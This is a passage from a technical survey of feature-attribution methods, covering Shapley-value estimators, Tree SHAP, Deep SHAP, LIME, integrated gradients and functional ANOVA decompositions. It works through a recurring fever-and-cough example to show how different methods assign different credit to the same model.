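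That suggests fitting something better than a linear function. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted decision trees to the sampled coalitions, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then use sampling to correct for the trees' errors. With 40 evaluations per feature on eight data sets, the average error was 11 times lower than that of the standard permutation sampler, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The gain varied widely, with an error about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the Adult census data but higher on a real-estate data set. For the data sets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was itself a forest of trees, because the true values would have been infeasible to compute otherwise, and this should favor a method that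 approximates models with trees.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built the OddSHAP estimator on the odd-even split. It uses boosted trees only to find the strongest interactions in the odd part, then runs a regression that includes them. The team compared 11 estimators on eight models with roughly 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, against 2.6 for the regression-adjusted method. The errors below are mean squared errors and are comparable only within a column.

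| Estimator | Film-review sentiment, 14 tokens | Breast cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted, with trees | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |
| Fixed design without high-order interactions | 0.0016 | 0.00000064 | not run |

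The method in the last row treats interactions among five or more features as zero. It outperforms every other method on the breast cancer model, which consists of trees, but does worse than plain permutation sampling on the sentiment model, a small language model called DistilBERT. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such interactions are negligible in tree models but not in deep networks. If so, an estimator's accuracy on tree models is a poor guide to its accuracy on language models.

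The language test is also small. Fourteen tokens (words or pieces of words) allow only 16,384 coalitions, few enough to run them all and check the answer. At 100 evaluations per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 100,000 runs of the model, and no one could check the result by running every coalition. OddSHAP's regression would add further computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of evaluations.

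### Tree SHAP

Decision trees allow exact computation of SHAP values without sampling. A tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A leaf's effect on the prediction therefore depends only on the features tested along its path, however many others the data contain. Boosted trees and random forests add up the outputs of many trees, and since Shapley values are additive, the attributions from each tree can be added up too.

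The slow version of the algorithm, which goes back to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), evaluates one coalition at a time. It starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch the input takes. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

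The fast version, Tree SHAP, does this for all coalitions in a single descent. At each split, coalitions that contain the feature being split on follow the input's branch, and the rest divide between the branches in proportion to the training counts. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size. If a feature appears again on the same path, the algorithm undoes its earlier effect on the tallies before applying the new one. At a leaf, it removes each feature on the path in turn to find how much that feature's presence changed the weight reaching the leaf, then credits the feature with that change times the leaf's value.

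For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, Tree SHAP runs in O(TLD²) time, which means its running time grows at most in proportion to TLD². The slow version takes O(TLM2^M), where M is the number of features. With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, TLD² is about 2.3 million, whether the data have 10 features or 1,000. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that getting low-variance estimates by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data alone.

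Path-dependent Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values, but for a value function that only approximates the conditional expectation. Suppose the sickness model is a tree trained on 100 people, of whom 40 have neither symptom, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 40 have both. The tree splits on fever first and then on cough. The average score is 1.8, and the average for patients with a fever is 2.6. The algorithm gets both of these right. If we know only that a patient has a cough, the algorithm follows both fever branches and weights them equally, because half of the 100 people have a fever. This gives 3.5. The correct average is 2.6, because 80 per cent of the people with a cough also have a fever.

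For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets (2.6 − 1.8)/2 + (2 − 3.5)/2 = −0.35, and cough gets 0.55. If the tree splits on cough first, the two values swap, although the new tree makes the same prediction for every patient. The exact conditional and interventional value functions both give 0.1 to each symptom. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees, and say this version is still the most widely used because it takes so little computation.

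Interventional Tree SHAP avoids the problem by explicitly assuming independence. It compares the input with one background example at a time. At each split, it follows a single branch if both would take it. Otherwise, it follows both branches and records which one the input takes and which one the background example takes. It then averages the attributions over the background examples. With R background examples, the running time is O(TRL), and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 examples. Because each comparison involves two concrete inputs, this version can also explain a transformed output, such as the model's error on a patient. Its drawback is that the running time grows with the amount of background data. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) removes most of this added time with an algorithm called WOODELF, which processes the background data once and then explains each input in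 time proportional to LD per tree.

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made the path-dependent version faster as well, cutting the time per tree from O(LD²) to O(LD), although Wettenstein and colleagues report that the method suffers from rounding errors. Wettenstein and colleagues' own algorithm uses a different formula for the Shapley value. The formula assumes that every other feature is present with probability p, independently of the rest, and averages the feature's expected marginal contribution over all p from 0 to 1. For fever, the expected contribution is 5(1 − p) − 3p, or 5 − 8p, and its average over p is 1. In a tree, the expected contribution is always a polynomial in p, so a standard numerical rule can compute its average from a few well-chosen values of p. Eight values give the exact average for paths with up to 16 distinct features. On longer paths, the error in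 their experiments stayed below what single-precision arithmetic can represent.

On 12 models built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, Quadrature-TreeSHAP ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. It also stayed accurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where Tree SHAP's attributions stopped adding up to the prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a method that was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests on graphics processors, by a factor of 5.46 on average. Both sets of figures come from the developers of the faster method.

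### Deep SHAP

A deep network has no paths with few features, but it does consist of simple parts. Deep SHAP computes SHAP values for each part and combines them by working backwards from the output, as DeepLIFT does. Suppose inputs xⱼ feed units yᵢ, which in turn feed the output f. For each connection, Deep SHAP computes a multiplier, the SHAP value per unit of difference from the average:

m(xⱼ → yᵢ) = φⱼ(yᵢ, x) / (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

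m(yᵢ → f) = φᵢ(f, y) / (yᵢ − E[yᵢ])

A chain rule joins the two layers, and multiplying by the input's own difference from the average gives its attribution:

m(xⱼ → f) = Σᵢ m(xⱼ → yᵢ) m(yᵢ → f)

φⱼ ≈ m(xⱼ → f) (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

The SHAP values of a single part of a neural network can be exact. Formulas exist for linear layers and for activation functions with one input, and Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm for the maximum of M inputs that takes O(M²) time instead of O(M2^M). The chain rule combines the parts by multiplying their slopes, which is correct only if each part responds linearly between its average and its actual value.

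For example, suppose a single unit returns 2a + b − 1, or zero when that is negative, and the input a = b = 1 is compared with a baseline of a = b = 0. The sum inside the unit rises from −1 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 2, so Deep SHAP gives the unit a slope of 2/3 and credits a with 4/3 and b with 2/3. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because b raises the output only when a is also 1. Deep SHAP's attributions still add up to the correct total, so checking their sum would not reveal that the credit is divided incorrectly.

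### Defaults in the shap library

Most users get these methods from shap, the Python library that Lundberg and Lee released. According to the SHAP documentation, its general-purpose explainer can choose an algorithm automatically, or the user can specify permutation, partition, tree or linear. Kernel SHAP, the method the 2017 paper is best known for, is not one of these options, so someone who reports "SHAP values" from the general explainer probably did not use it.

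For trees, Lundberg and colleagues made the path-dependent version the default in 2019. The documentation for the current SHAP tree explainer lists "auto" as the default and lets users choose the interventional or path-dependent version explicitly. Only the interventional version requires background data, because the path-dependent version can use the training counts already stored in the model. Whether a user supplies background data can therefore determine which value function the attributions describe. For XGBoost models, the path-dependent option uses XGBoost's own code. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged the CPU version of their algorithm into that code for the release after 3.2.0, so shap users will get the faster computation without changing anything.

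## Explanation by local approximation and by gradients

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting a linear function to a model's outputs. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue that eight popular methods, including several that only compute gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one near an input. On this view, the methods differ only in which altered inputs count as near and in how they measure the error of the fit.

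### Eight methods as one fitting problem

Han and colleagues call their framework local function approximation. Let f be the complex model, x₀ the input, and G a class of simple models. A random perturbation ξ, drawn from a distribution Z, alters x₀ by addition or multiplication. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

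The distribution Z is the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the loss. Han and colleagues consider a loss valid only if zero expected loss means that g equals f on every altered input in the neighbourhood. In all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the attributions.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | Gradient matching |
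| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | The whole input multiplied by a number very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by an exponential kernel | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
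| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error on the drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's value.

The gradient-matching loss brings the gradient methods into the framework. It compares slopes instead of outputs:

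ℓ = ‖ ∇f − ∇g ‖², with both gradients taken with respect to ξ

The gradient of a linear function g is the same everywhere and equals its weights. The weights with the smallest average squared distance to a collection of gradients are the mean of those gradients. When Gaussian noise is added to the input, this mean is the SmoothGrad attribution, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. Multiplying the whole input by numbers between 0 and 1 instead moves it along the straight line from zero to x₀. The chain rule then multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, so the mean is the integrated gradients attribution with a baseline of zero. Matching gradients does not determine the constant term of g, which Han and colleagues set to f(0).

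LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the framework almost by definition. Occlusion is harder to include, because Han and colleagues have to fit g to the drop in output when one feature is set to zero, not to the output itself. In the sickness example, occlusion gives each symptom a weight of −3. A linear function with those weights returns −6 for the patient with both symptoms, while the model returns 2. So although occlusion's weights minimise a loss, the linear function they define does not approximate the model.

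### How the neighbourhood can flip a sign

LIME's exponential kernel gives an altered input the weight exp(−D/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For the patient with a fever and a cough, suppose D is the number of symptoms removed and σ is set so that each removal halves the weight. The input with both symptoms then has weight 1, each input with one symptom has weight 1/2, and the input with no symptoms has weight 1/4.

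Fitting φ₀ + φ_fever z₁ + φ_cough z₂ to the four sickness scores with these weights gives φ₀ = 32/9 and −1/3 for each symptom. The fitted line gives about 3.6 for no symptoms, 3.2 for one and 2.9 for two. Under the Shapley kernel, which forces an exact match on the empty and full coalitions, each symptom gets +1. Each fit correctly solves its own least-squares problem on the same model and the same four scores, but fever lowers this patient's score according to the first fit and raises it according to the second.

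A general formula shows where the sign changes. If each removal multiplies the weight by r instead of by 1/2, each symptom's attribution is

(5r − 3) / (1 + r)

This is an average of the symptom's two marginal contributions, +5 and −3, with weights in the ratio r to 1. In a very narrow neighbourhood, r is near 0 and the attribution is close to −3, the value occlusion gives. With r = 1, all four coalitions count equally and the attribution is 1, which for two features matches the Shapley value. The sign changes at r = 0.6. LIME users set the kernel width, so two of them could get opposite signs without either making a mistake.

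The attributions also depend on whether g has a constant term. Han and colleagues write g without one, so g must equal zero for the patient with no symptoms. With the same weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, each symptom then gets +1.8.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues generalise cases like this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst-case loss is at least d(f, G).

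In the sickness table, d(f, G) is 2 when the loss is absolute error and a constant term is allowed. The additive function 2 + z₁ + z₂ is wrong by exactly 2 points in every row, and no additive function does better, because none can reproduce the −8 interaction. The Shapley explanation is exact for patients with both symptoms or neither, but is off by 4 points for patients with one.

The proof defines a neighbourhood that stretches from x₀ to the input on which the explanation has its largest error. That input can be arbitrarily far from x₀, so the explanation may fail only on inputs that nobody cares about. The theorem establishes that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies a neighbourhood. The sickness score is stronger evidence that the choice of neighbourhood matters in practice, because two neighbourhoods on the same four patients give opposite signs.

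### Recovering a model that is already simple

If f is a simple model in G, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a test called model recovery, which a method passes if some setting of its noise distribution makes it return f.

For the linear risk score that rises by 0.2 points per year of age, methods that add continuous noise return the weight, 0.2, and pass. Integrated gradients, gradient × input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion return the weight times the input, which is 12 for a 60-year-old patient with a baseline of zero, and fail. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in the loss, which compares f at the altered input with g at the perturbation ξ. Comparing both functions at the altered input fixes the problem. For integrated gradients, this means leaving out the final multiplication by the input.

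This failure seems to be mostly a matter of units, since dividing 12 by the patient's age gives 0.2. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defend the multiplication on the grounds that it measures something different. They call an attribution local if it describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, and global if it measures a feature's effect against a baseline, as the product does. The gradient and the Shapley value for age differ in the same way. The model-recovery test requires local attributions, so methods designed to produce global ones fail it.

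Some failures remain even when the units are right. Suppose f contains the term sin(wx), and wx is a multiple of π for the input in question. The term is then zero both at the input and when x is set to zero, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all treat the feature as irrelevant, however sharply the output changes between the two values. Rescaling cannot fix this, because these methods never run the model at values of x in between.

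### Three experiments and the advice drawn from them

Han and colleagues checked the theory on two data sets with continuous features. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 observations and 20 features for predicting a country's life expectancy. The other, HELOC, has 9,871 home-equity credit applications and 24 features for predicting whether the applicant kept up with payments. They trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each data set, and explained the models' predictions for 100 random test points.

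Their first experiment compared the Captum library's implementations of seven methods with the matching versions built from the framework. The explanations were closest where the theory predicts a match. The methods also formed two clusters, one containing SmoothGrad and plain gradients and the other containing the five methods that scale with the input.

In the second experiment, on the linear models, SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while the other five methods recovered the weights times the input. This follows from the algebra, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

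The third experiment was meant to illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If a method ranks features well, altering its lowest-ranked features should change the prediction little. When they set the features to zero, the five input-scaled methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Altering the top-ranked features gave the same pattern.

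The same split would appear for a purely linear model, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear output by the weight times the input, whereas adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise, so each group scores better on the test that matches its units. The WHO models may well have been close to linear, since the linear regression had a test error of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the three networks only lowered this to between 8.1 and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly curved models, but it does show that the choice of perturbation largely determines which methods score best.

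For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, plain gradients, C-LIME, or integrated gradients and gradient × input without the multiplication by the input. For binary inputs, such as words that are present or absent, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, because a gradient describes the model's behavior at partly present words, which no real input contains. For features with several separate levels, none of the eight methods passes their test, so they suggest using the framework to design a new one. The advice for binary inputs is better supported than the advice for continuous ones, which depends on wanting local attributions.

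### Modified gradients

Five years earlier, Ancona and colleagues had unified a smaller set of methods by looking at how they pass scores backwards through a network. In an ordinary network, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function f to it. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes f′(z) along it. Ancona and colleagues proved that two backward methods do the same calculation but replace f′(z) with a different number.

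One example is a single rectified unit that computes z = x₁ − x₂ − 1 and returns z if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), z rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Slope used at the unit | Multiplied by | Attributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) = 1 | Input | 3 and −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε-rule | f(z)/z = 1 | Input | 3 and −1 |
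| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Change in f(z) / change in z = 1/2 | Input minus baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The ε-rule divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the weighted sum, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. For a rectifier, f(z)/z always equals the slope, so the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient × input on networks with only rectifiers. Sarpong and Commey state this equivalence for networks without biases, the constants that units add to their sums. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in z, which makes the equivalence hold for networks with biases too.

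The formula also explains when the ε-rule fails. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, whereas the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that on networks with such units the ε-rule concentrated its scores on a few features and did not produce meaningful attributions.

DeepLIFT's slope is the unit's average slope between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients also averages slopes, and for the single unit it gives the same 1.5 and −0.5, because the unit is active along half of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The two methods can differ in deeper networks because the chain rule doesn't hold for average slopes. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good one-step approximation to integrated gradients, especially on simple models.

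The approximation fails when a network multiplies signals together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example h = max(x₁ − 1, 0) × max(x₂, 0), which outputs 1 at (2, 1). With a baseline of zero, the modified-gradient form of DeepLIFT attributes 1 to each input. These attributions sum to 2 rather than 1, so this form lacks completeness, which DeepLIFT's developers designed the method to have. Integrated gradients attributes 3/4 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂, which sum to 1.

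### Averaging the gradient along a path

Occlusion is also an average gradient. Ancona and colleagues write it as the feature's value times its mean derivative as that feature alone rises from zero and the others stay at their actual values. Integrated gradients averages the same gradient as all the features rise together. Shapley values, with a fixed baseline, average it as the features rise one at a time, over every order.

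The function f = x₁x₂² makes the differences visible. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient is (x₂², 2x₁x₂), which is (1, 2) at this input. At the point (t, t) on the line from the baseline, the gradient is (t², 2t²), and averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because either feature alone produces 0 and the two together produce 1. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because setting either one to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0.

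Integrated gradients is a kind of Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, identify it with the Aumann–Shapley method, a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for games with a continuum of players. We can see the connection by cutting each feature of x₁x₂² into equal pieces, treating every piece as a player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's pieces. x₁ gets 1/2 with one piece per feature, 5/12 with two, and 0.35 with ten, and its value approaches 1/3 as the pieces get smaller. When many small pieces are added in random order, both features increase at nearly the same rate, so the process stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input.

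Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think that equal division is naive for functions like x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. When both features are 2 units above the baseline, the Shapley value splits the output of 2¹⁰¹ in half, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the number of times each feature enters the product. That seems right for continuous features but is less attractive for binary ones. If x₂ can only be 0 or 1, then x₂² equals x₂, so the models x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ are equal on every possible input. The Shapley values are the same for both models, but integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3) for the first and (1/2, 1/2) for the second. This difference comes entirely from inputs that can't occur.

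### Axioms and uniqueness for integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and justified the method from axioms, much as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP in the same year. The paper treats two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for a feature that changes the prediction. A plain gradient can violate this axiom where the output has levelled off. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if their units are wired differently. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, most known methods violate at least one of these axioms.

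They also claimed that integrated gradients is unique. They argued first that only path methods, which average the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy a list of axioms, and second that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, gave counterexamples to the claim about path methods and pointed out that cost-sharing results don't carry over directly to machine learning models. Lerma and Lucas (2021) found other paths that treat interchangeable features alike. Such a path is straight when two features share the same baseline and value, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, and bends otherwise.

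Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding requirements. One is that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this requirement, completeness, linearity and zero attribution for features the function ignores are exactly those that average over paths on which no feature moves backwards. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients belongs to this family, but so does the Shapley value, which averages over n! paths for n features.

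Something further has to separate the two, and the four characterisations in the 2025 paper do this in different ways:

- Among methods that use a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike and gives the same attributions when a feature changes units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- Proportionality can replace the restriction to one path. It requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value.
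- A monotonicity condition can do the same work. It requires that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the steeper feature gets at least as much credit per unit of change, even when the two features belong to different models.
- One can also start from the rule for products, which gives x₁x₂² the split (1/3, 2/3), and extend it to other smooth functions through their Taylor series.

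Restricting the choice to a single path excludes the Shapley value by assumption, so the proportionality axiom offers a more interesting comparison. The function (x₁ + x₂)³ outputs 27 at (1, 2). Integrated gradients attributes 9 and 18 to the two features, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value attributes 10 and 17. If the features are dollars two people put into the same fund, 9 and 18 is the obvious answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

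Their theorems also leave out cases where integrated gradients is undefined. For example, f = max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because x₁ = x₂ at every point on it.

### Why DeepLIFT fits one class and not the other

Lundberg and Lee include DeepLIFT in their framework of additive methods, while Han and colleagues exclude it from theirs. The difference arises because DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so its attributions can differ between networks that compute the same function. The rectified unit from before returns max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0). A network with two units can return max(max(x₁ − 1, 0) − x₂, 0), which is the same function whenever x₂ is not negative. For the input (3, 1), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 on the one-unit network. On the two-unit network, the inner unit has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer unit has a slope of 1, so DeepLIFT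 gives 2 and −1.

Both of DeepLIFT's answers sum to the output of 1, which is enough to place it in Lundberg and Lee's class. Han and colleagues, by contrast, define an explanation as the best fit to a function. The two networks compute the same function, so the fitting problem is the same for both, given the same neighbourhood and loss. Because DeepLIFT gives the two networks different answers, it can't be solving that problem.

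Han and colleagues exclude layer-wise relevance propagation for the same reason. But on networks with only rectifiers, its ε-rule equals gradient × input, one of their eight methods. Whether layer-wise relevance propagation counts as a function approximation therefore depends on the network and on the version of the rule.

### Backward rules as a two-player game

Ancona and colleagues left out the αβ-rule, a widely used form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rule gives α times a unit's score to the inputs that raised its sum and −β times the score to those that lowered it, with α − β = 1. On the one-unit network at (3, 1), α = 1 and β = 0 gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing, although x₂ lowered the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, x₁ gets 2, x₂ gets −0.5, and the bias gets the remaining −0.5.

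*A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) unifies gradients and the αβ-rule by describing the backward pass as a game. The longer version, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a network of rectifiers is the value of a two-player game on its graph. Two opponents move from the output back towards the inputs, and an attribution measures how much weight reaches each feature. This differs from the game behind SHAP, where the features are the players.

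In the version that yields gradients, the current player stops at an inactive unit and continues at an active one. Play then moves to one of the unit's inputs with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight, and the stakes are multiplied by the sum of those absolute values. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. In the one-unit network, both weights have absolute value 1, so play reaches each feature with probability 1/2 and the stakes double. Feature x₁ therefore receives a total of 1/2 × 2 = 1 on the first player's turn, and x₂ receives the same total on the opponent's. Subtracting the opponent's total from the first player's for each feature gives 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which is the gradient.

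For the αβ-rule, the players choose the route themselves. They prefer inputs with large contributions but are also rewarded for spreading their choices, and a temperature parameter sets the size of that reward. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, the weights that reach the features reproduce the αβ-rule on ReLU networks. Lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the dominant routes, and other changes to the game make the players avoid units that respond strongly to input noise. Each change corresponds to a new backward rule. For transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed and let relevance flow only through the values that attention combines, so the result doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

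One of the new rules outperformed every baseline at localisation on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. This is modest evidence of faithfulness, because localisation measures whether relevance falls on the labelled object, not whether the model relied on it, and Zimmermann and colleagues chose the configuration for its localisation. Their more distinctive finding is that when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, the distribution of routes could change clearly even where the heat maps still looked alike, so comparing routes can reveal a difference that comparing heat maps misses.

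The game describes backward rules in common terms but gives no reason to prefer particular values of α and β. It also describes the network's wiring, not just the function the network computes. Han and colleagues think dependence on the wiring disqualifies a method, but someone who wants to know how a particular network routes its signals needs that dependence.

### A claim to cover everything linear

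Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, a single-author preprint, makes a broader claim. It covers any attribution that is additive, linear in the model and continuous. Each such attribution, Fanale argues, has a unique representation as a weighted average of marginal contributions:

φᵢ = ∫ w(q) Δᵢ(q) dμ(q)

Here Δᵢ(q) is feature i's contribution at q, w is a weight, and q ranges over coalitions, points on a path or both. The argument relies on the Riesz representation theorem, which allows continuous linear rules to be written as integrals. Fanale lists SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and a linearised form of Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, as special cases.

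The preprint's own qualifications narrow this considerably. The representation holds for one feature at a time, so a method's weights, and even the set that q ranges over, can differ between features. Standard Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because its last step sets negative values to zero, which isn't linear. Fanale also credits Ancona and colleagues with expressing Grad-CAM as gradient × input, but their paper explicitly leaves Grad-CAM out of scope. Fanale says that the GRALIS theorem coincides with the path-averaging result of Lundstrom and colleagues where the two overlap.

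Fanale's new estimator combines coalitions with gradient paths. With Shapley weights, it counts an interaction among d features at only 1/d of its true size. The −8 interaction between fever and cough would count as −4, so the attributions would sum to 6 for a patient who scores 2. Fanale derives this shortfall and gives a formula for correcting it. The preprint's experimental evidence is a preliminary test on 1,187 breast-tissue images, and Fanale's companion paper contains the fuller comparison.

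## Explanation by splitting a model into main effects and interactions

Attribution methods give fever +5, +1 or −3 depending only on how they treat the −8 that arises when fever and cough occur together. Functional decomposition writes the model's output as a sum of main effects, one for each feature, and joint effects, one for each group of features, so the −8 remains a separate term. An attribution method is then a rule for dividing the joint effects among the features.

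### The Möbius transform

The Möbius transform computes these terms from the value function:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every coalition T inside S, including S itself and the empty coalition. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend of S. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller coalition inside S accounts for. For the sickness score:

m(fever) = 5 − 0 = 5

m(cough) = 5 − 0 = 5

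m(fever, cough) = 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8

Adding up the dividends of all coalitions inside T gives back v(T), so the dividends contain the same information as the original table. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features involved, so fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1. Measuring fever's effect by adding it to a healthy person gives 5, which includes none of the −8, while measuring it by deleting fever from the patient gives −3, which includes all of it.

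Giving each feature a single number hides the interaction, because a model in which each symptom adds 1 point would also give the patient attributions of 1 and 1. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that nobody can tell from the Shapley values whether a model consists of main effects or complicated interactions. A feature can even get an attribution of zero while taking part in several interactions, because the terms cancel. If the joint effect of fever and cough were −10, both symptoms would get 0, although either one alone would still raise the score to 5.

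Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, turn this into a general formula for the attribution of a feature or group S:

A(S) = Σ w(S, T) m(T)

Each method corresponds to a table of weights w. For a single feature, the Shapley value gives weight 1/|T| to every T that contains the feature. The formula also covers causal mediation analysis, which traces how a treatment affects an outcome through intermediate variables. In that analysis, fever's 5 is a "pure indirect effect" and its −3 is a "total indirect effect". Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call a method faithful if w(S, T) is zero whenever S and T have no features in common. The methods behind all three of fever's numbers meet this weak condition, so the formula shows how the methods differ but gives little reason to choose one.

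### Functional ANOVA

Dividends describe a single prediction. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), an older tool from statistics, decomposes the whole function:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Each component is the average of F over the features outside it, minus all the components of lower order. Take the population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough:

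| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fever's effect | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cough's effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Sickness score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

When the features are independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the output. Here the variances are 0.25 for fever, 0.25 for cough and 4 for their interaction, for a total of 4.5. The interaction therefore accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the score.

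The patient's joint effect is −2 here but −8 when the patient is compared with a healthy person, so interactions depend on the value function, as attributions do.

### Placing methods on common axes

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) combine the two decompositions. They define three versions of functional ANOVA, which fill in absent features from a fixed baseline, from their own distribution, or from their distribution given the present features. They prove that, for a single prediction, the dividends are the ANOVA components evaluated at that input.

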